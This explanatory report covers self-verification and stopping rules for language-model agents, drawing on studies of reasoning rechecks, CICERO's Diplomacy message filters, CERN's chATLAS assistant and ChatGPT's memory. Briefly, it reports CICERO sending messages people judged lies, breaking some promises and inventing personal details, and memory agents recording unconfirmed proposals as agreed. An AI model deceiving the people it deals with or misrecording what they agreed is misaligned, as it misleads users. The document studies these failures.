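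### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop as soon as the model confirms its answer. *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this rule on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, with up to three rounds. The model averaged 2.06 calls and 1,061 tokens per question, which the paper reports as 60% fewer tokens than three full answers. But the model almost always confirmed its first answer, so a single answer is the more useful comparison. The rule used 19% more tokens than a single answer and did not measurably change accuracy.

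If a model retries only when it judges its answer wrong, self-checking can have no effect without anyone noticing. Mirzaei tested Reflexion, a method in which the model reflects on its mistakes before retrying. The 1.5B model judged its answers to all 300 problems correct, so it never retried. Developers can detect this by recording how often a check rejects an answer.

Sometimes it is best not to check at all. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, a second call on 164 programming problems fixed 4 programs and broke 51, lowering accuracy from 95.1% to 66.5%. The researchers then let the system skip the second call when the model was confident. It skipped 163 of the 164 calls, and accuracy stayed at 95.1%, the same as without checking. Such a rule is useful only if the model is less confident about its wrong answers than about its right ones.

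Another rule is to stop when the text hardly changes. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that when a model repeatedly refines a text, its changes shrink roughly exponentially until only small fluctuations remain. The paper suggests stopping once the changes have stayed below a threshold for several rounds. This saves calls that would only reword the text, but it doesn't protect against false statements, because a wrong date such as "14 March" can stay in the text from the first draft to the last.

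Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, derived a rule that weighs improvement against cost. Their program runs the model's code, gives it a score *x* between 0 and 1, and keeps the best version so far. Suppose a score of *x* is worth β*x* dollars, another round costs *c* dollars, and a round raises the best score by *G*(*x*) on average. Another round is worthwhile while

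β · *G*(*x*) > *c*

If *G*(*x*) shrinks as the score rises, the program can stop as soon as the inequality fails. The best score never goes down, so later rounds would not be worth running either. The same score threshold therefore applies in every round.

Over ten rounds on 50 programming tasks, three models made most of their improvement in the first three or four, while cost rose in proportion to the number of rounds. Each round cost 1 cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and a quarter of a cent with Gemini Flash-Lite 3.1. On 50 other tasks, the threshold rule gave the best balance of score and cost in every combination of three models and four values of β. The best fixed number of rounds depended on β, so a developer who uses the same number for every task will spend too much on some and too little on others.

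Gains from repairing computer-generated websites levelled off at a similar point. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, reduced the average number of defects per site from 12.4 to 4.2 in three rounds, and further rounds helped little. In both studies, programs supplied at least part of the feedback. An agent that checks its replies unaided lacks this feedback and has to rely on its own judgment, which is much less reliable.

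The same reasoning can still guide a shop that has measured its check's accuracy. In the earlier example, 7.7% of drafts that pass one check are wrong. A second independent check would catch 70% of those, or 5.4% of all replies that reach it. If a check costs 0.9 cents, as in the sofa example, and we ignore false rejections, the second check is worthwhile when preventing a wrong reply is worth at least 17 cents. That threshold rises to 48 cents for a third check and about 1.40 dollars for a fourth. A wrong delivery date can easily cost a shop more than that, but these thresholds hold only if the checks' mistakes are independent.

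## What is seen in reasoning traces and in deployed systems

To apply such thresholds, a shop needs to know how often its agent's checks catch errors in real use. Some evidence comes from observing the text models write while reasoning and the systems people use. These observations show real delays and mistakes, but seldom what an agent would have said without the check.

### Rechecks inside a model's reasoning

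Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before answering, and in it they often check their own work unprompted, with sentences such as "Let me double-check the arithmetic here". *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, February 2026) examined how often these rechecks changed anything.

Researchers collected solutions to mathematics problems from four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, split them into steps at line breaks, and had GPT-5 label the steps. In many cases, a third or more of the steps commented on the model's own reasoning. GPT-5 sorted these into changes of strategy and rechecks of an earlier result. For Qwen3-8B, 40 to 58% were rechecks. 85 to 95% of rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

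Some of the confirmed results may have been wrong, because GPT-5 was instructed to put rechecks that missed a real error or introduced a new one in the same category as those that confirmed a correct result.

A human expert also labelled 1,000 of the steps and agreed with GPT-5 on 88.7% of them (kappa 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). In most of the disagreements, GPT-5 had said it could not classify the step. By the expert's labels, 54 of 482 rechecks (11%) corrected an error. This share may depend on how researchers select rechecks. In a separate collection of 10,000 rechecks from older competition problems, GPT-5 labelled about 30% as necessary.

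A good check will also have a high confirmation rate if the model rarely makes mistakes. If 93% of a model's intermediate results are right, a perfect check will confirm 93% of them. To judge whether rechecks are useful, researchers have to compare the model's performance with and without them.

Long and colleagues interrupted the model when a recheck was likely to be unnecessary. A small classifier detects the start of a recheck, and a keyword search finds the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, the program inserts a sentence saying that the result needs no further checking. The researchers compared this with interrupting every recheck. The table shows accuracy over 2,294 solutions per model and the reduction in tokens.

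| Model | No interruption | Every recheck interrupted | Only rechecks judged useless interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6%, 11.4% fewer tokens | 81.4%, 8.6% fewer tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2%, 11.0% fewer tokens | 65.8%, 7.8% fewer tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2%, 12.7% fewer tokens | 83.5%, 8.9% fewer tokens |

The selective method saved 8 to 9% of tokens, and its effects on accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The saving of up to 20.3% in the paper's abstract comes from interrupting every recheck on one set of problems, whereas the selective method saved at most 16.8% on any set.

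Interrupting every recheck lowered the accuracy of all three models, so the rare corrections probably mattered, but they took many tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the rechecks used about 1,300 tokens per problem and produced 1.4 more right answers per hundred problems, or about 93,000 tokens per additional right answer. The figure was 77,000 for QwQ-32B and 38,000 for the DeepSeek model. At the output price in the sofa example, an additional right answer would cost between 75 cents and 1.90 dollars, which is a lot for a homework problem but little compared with the cost of sending a lorry on the wrong day.

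The wording of the interruption mattered too. When the program inserted only "No need to check", the model sometimes replied "But let me check" and started again. All the problems were mathematical, so the savings may differ in dialogue.

### CICERO's filters

CICERO, Meta's Diplomacy agent, checked its messages before sending them to human opponents. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at once. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes 40 online games that CICERO played against 82 people, who did not know they were playing with an AI. CICERO sent 5,277 messages and scored more than twice the human average.

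A planning program first chose a move for CICERO and a move for it to seek from the other player. A language model then wrote a message to fit this plan. Experts rated unfiltered drafts in 126 situations. When the model was given only the conversation, 62% of its drafts were consistent with the state of the game. This rose to 84% when it was also given the board and recent moves, and to 87% when it was given the plan as well. The added information therefore prevented many errors before any check took place.

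Several filters then checked each draft. The main one consisted of 16 classifiers, each trained to distinguish human messages from corrupted ones, such as a message with a place name swapped. If any classifier was confident enough that a draft was nonsense, the program rejected it. On 362 messages labelled by experts, the filter caught 83% of the nonsensical ones.

The filter also rejected many good messages. In their supplement, Bakhtin and colleagues describe the 1,448 messages used to tune it, of which 348 were nonsense. The filter caught 90.2% of the nonsense but rejected 63.2% of all the messages, so it rejected about 55% of the sensible ones. By the formula for retrying until a check accepts, nonsense would fall from 24% of drafts to about 6% of accepted messages, or to about 11% at the 83% catch rate.

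Such a high rate of false rejection was tolerable because CICERO could write another message. At the tuning set's rejection rate, it needed an average of 2.7 drafts to produce one that passed this filter. In the live games, the filter rejected 53% of drafts. The other players never saw the rejected drafts, and CICERO waited at least 15 seconds before sending a message anyway.

To detect messages that contradicted CICERO's own plan, another filter estimated whether sending each message would make the planned move less likely. In a test on 1,013 messages, it caught 13 of the 20 contradictions (65%). It also rejected 24% of the other messages, or about 18 consistent messages for every contradiction it caught. A Diplomacy expert who reviewed rejected messages from five practice games found that most were not clear contradictions, but many were bad or vague for other reasons.

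The program also blocked about 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "previous game", because the model tended to generate false details about its personal life and past games. Another filter removed messages likely to harm CICERO's position, for example by revealing an attack. In situations where this filter applied, experts with a preference chose the messages it kept, rather than those it rejected, 62% of the time.

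Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO still occasionally sent other players messages that misdescribed the game or contradicted its plans. They suspect that opponents overlooked these errors because turns lasted only five minutes and people make similar mistakes.

### What human players made of CICERO's messages

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 more games, each with two to four people and CICERO in the remaining places. This time the players knew that an AI was playing. They marked each message they received as true or a lie, and marked their own lies as they sent them.

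People marked 14.4% of CICERO's 6,960 messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But recipients detected only five of the 45 lies that players admitted to telling other people. People may have marked some of CICERO's honest mistakes as lies, or distrusted messages that seemed to come from a machine.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also used a program to compare the moves players promised with the moves they made. By this measure, CICERO broke a promise in 0.76% of its messages to people, and people did so in 1.5% of their messages to each other. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were actual broken promises, and it missed 29% of the broken promises. It also couldn't detect false statements about the board or earlier messages, which were the main target of CICERO's nonsense filter.

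CICERO's wins in 20 of the 24 games are weak evidence about the quality of its messages. In 180 games among copies of CICERO, players using the best form of communication averaged 0.2 more supply centres (the territories that decide the game) than players sending random messages from old games. The 95% interval for this difference was −0.5 to 0.9.

Neither study compared live games with and without the filters, so it is unknown how many false messages the filters prevented or whether they helped CICERO win.

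### A check that developers left out

Developers of systems for daily use may decide that a check is not worth the wait. *chATLAS* (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, October 2026) describes an assistant for the roughly 6,000 members of the ATLAS experiment at the physics laboratory CERN. The assistant has been in continuous use since April 2024 and answers questions using more than 30,000 internal documents. When a user asks a follow-up question, a small model rewrites it so that it makes sense on its own. The program then searches by keyword and by meaning.

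Egan and colleagues tested a further layer in which a model judged the answer and requested a new one if it was too poor. This worked best when the judge and the writer were different models, which fits the evidence on shared errors. The layer corrected more than 15% of initially wrong answers. They left it out because it added delay and complexity, but kept the code for possible later use.

It is unclear how much accuracy they gave up, because the layer may also have made some right answers wrong. If 80% of answers were right at first, making just under 4% of those wrong would cancel the gain. The correction rate comes from benchmark questions, most of which a model wrote from the documents. Real questions can be vaguer or need several documents.

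They made a similar choice about search. Merging the two result lists by rank raised a score for finding the right document from about 50% to 65%. Reranking the results with another model raised it to 71%, but they left this step out because it required running the model once for every candidate document.

Most of the improvements the developers kept take place before anyone asks a question. They trained the embedding model on questions and answers about ATLAS and had a language model write a short description of each passage's context. Together, these changes more than doubled how often the right document ranked first on the most difficult set of documents. This work happens when developers add or update documents, so users don't have to wait for it.

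Egan and colleagues accepted one extra model call at the start of each request. The model blocks dangerous questions and sends questions about who holds a particular post to the official database. This call is short, whereas judging an answer can lead to rewriting it.

Users can vote on each answer, but few do, so the votes can't show how often the deployed assistant is wrong or how many of its errors the omitted layer would have caught.

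### What ChatGPT stores

Many more people use memory in general assistants than use chATLAS. ChatGPT saves short notes about a user and can use them in later chats. Since April 2025 it has also been able to draw on past chats directly, as Willison (2025) noted in *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) studied the chat records of 80 users, who had requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law and donated it. The records contained 2,050 saved notes from 65 users. In the conversations that produced notes, ChatGPT saved about one for every eleven messages from the user. A search for words such as "remember" and "store" found an explicit request in only 4% of cases. The search may have missed requests worded differently, but a larger study, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, similarly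 found signs of a request for only 0.6% of 12,112 notes from 766 users.

Garimella reports that about 65% of the notes contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. Another 5.8% identified people other than the user, such as children or colleagues, and two notes contained working login details. GPT-5 assigned these labels, and Garimella warns that some may be wrong.

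### How often the notes are wrong

Neither audit directly measured how many notes were false. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* comes closest, reporting that 84% of notes shared wording with something the user had written. It concludes that most notes represent the conversations faithfully, although ChatGPT sometimes inferred slightly more than the user had said.

Shared wording is weak evidence that a note is accurate. For example, a note that the sofa will arrive on 14 March could repeat the customer's words and still be out of date. The remaining 16% of notes could be correct summaries in different words.

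*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (October 2026) tested for errors of this kind in two other personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, by replaying prepared conversations to them and examining what they stored. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed in 86 to 100% of cases. For example, if the shop's agent suggested delivery on 21 March and the customer changed the subject, the memory might record that the two had agreed on that date. A later check against this memory would accept the date as agreed.

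Hermes also kept outdated values in 27 to 47% of cases after the user had revised them. OpenJarvis preserved the limits on a proposal, such as that it applied to one occasion only, in just 4 to 11% of stored cases. These percentages come from conversations prepared to test such situations, so they don't measure how often the errors occur in ordinary use.

OpenAI has published scores for ChatGPT's newer memory, which builds a longer profile of the user. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*, the score for taking preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for keeping information fresh rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in a year. By OpenAI's own measure, the memory is still far from always current. These test scores don't measure how many users receive an outdated answer.

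### Whether users notice

Users can inspect and correct what ChatGPT remembers, but neither audit reports how often they find mistakes. Since ChatGPT creates nearly all notes without being asked, many users may not know that a given note exists. The newer memory is harder to inspect. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* reports that OpenAI acknowledges the summary page may not show everything ChatGPT remembers.

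Removing a mistake can take several steps. OpenAI advises users to delete both the saved note and the chat where they first shared the information, because deleting the chat alone may leave the note in place. The information can also remain in files and connected apps.

A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that a memory is accurate. In the WikiChat study, some people missed false answers shown on screen. A false memory is harder to notice because the user may see only the reply it influences.

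### Measuring a check in live use

Developers can learn more from a live system if they keep the drafts that a check rejects. Suppose the furniture shop's check passes 78% of drafts, as in the worked example. If people graded 200 accepted and 200 rejected drafts, about 8% of the accepted drafts and 64% of the rejected ones would be wrong. The shop could then estimate how many errors the check caught and how many good drafts it rejected.

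This still wouldn't show how the conversation would have continued without the check. A customer might have corrected a wrong date in the next message. To find out, the shop could switch the check off in a random selection of conversations, preferably ones where a mistake would do little harm.

The number of replies the shop needs to grade depends on how accurate the agent already is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in wrong replies from 20% to 7.7%, it would need to grade about 120 replies with the check and 120 without, assuming errors are independent. To have the same chance of detecting a drop from 3% to 2%, it would need about 3,800 of each.
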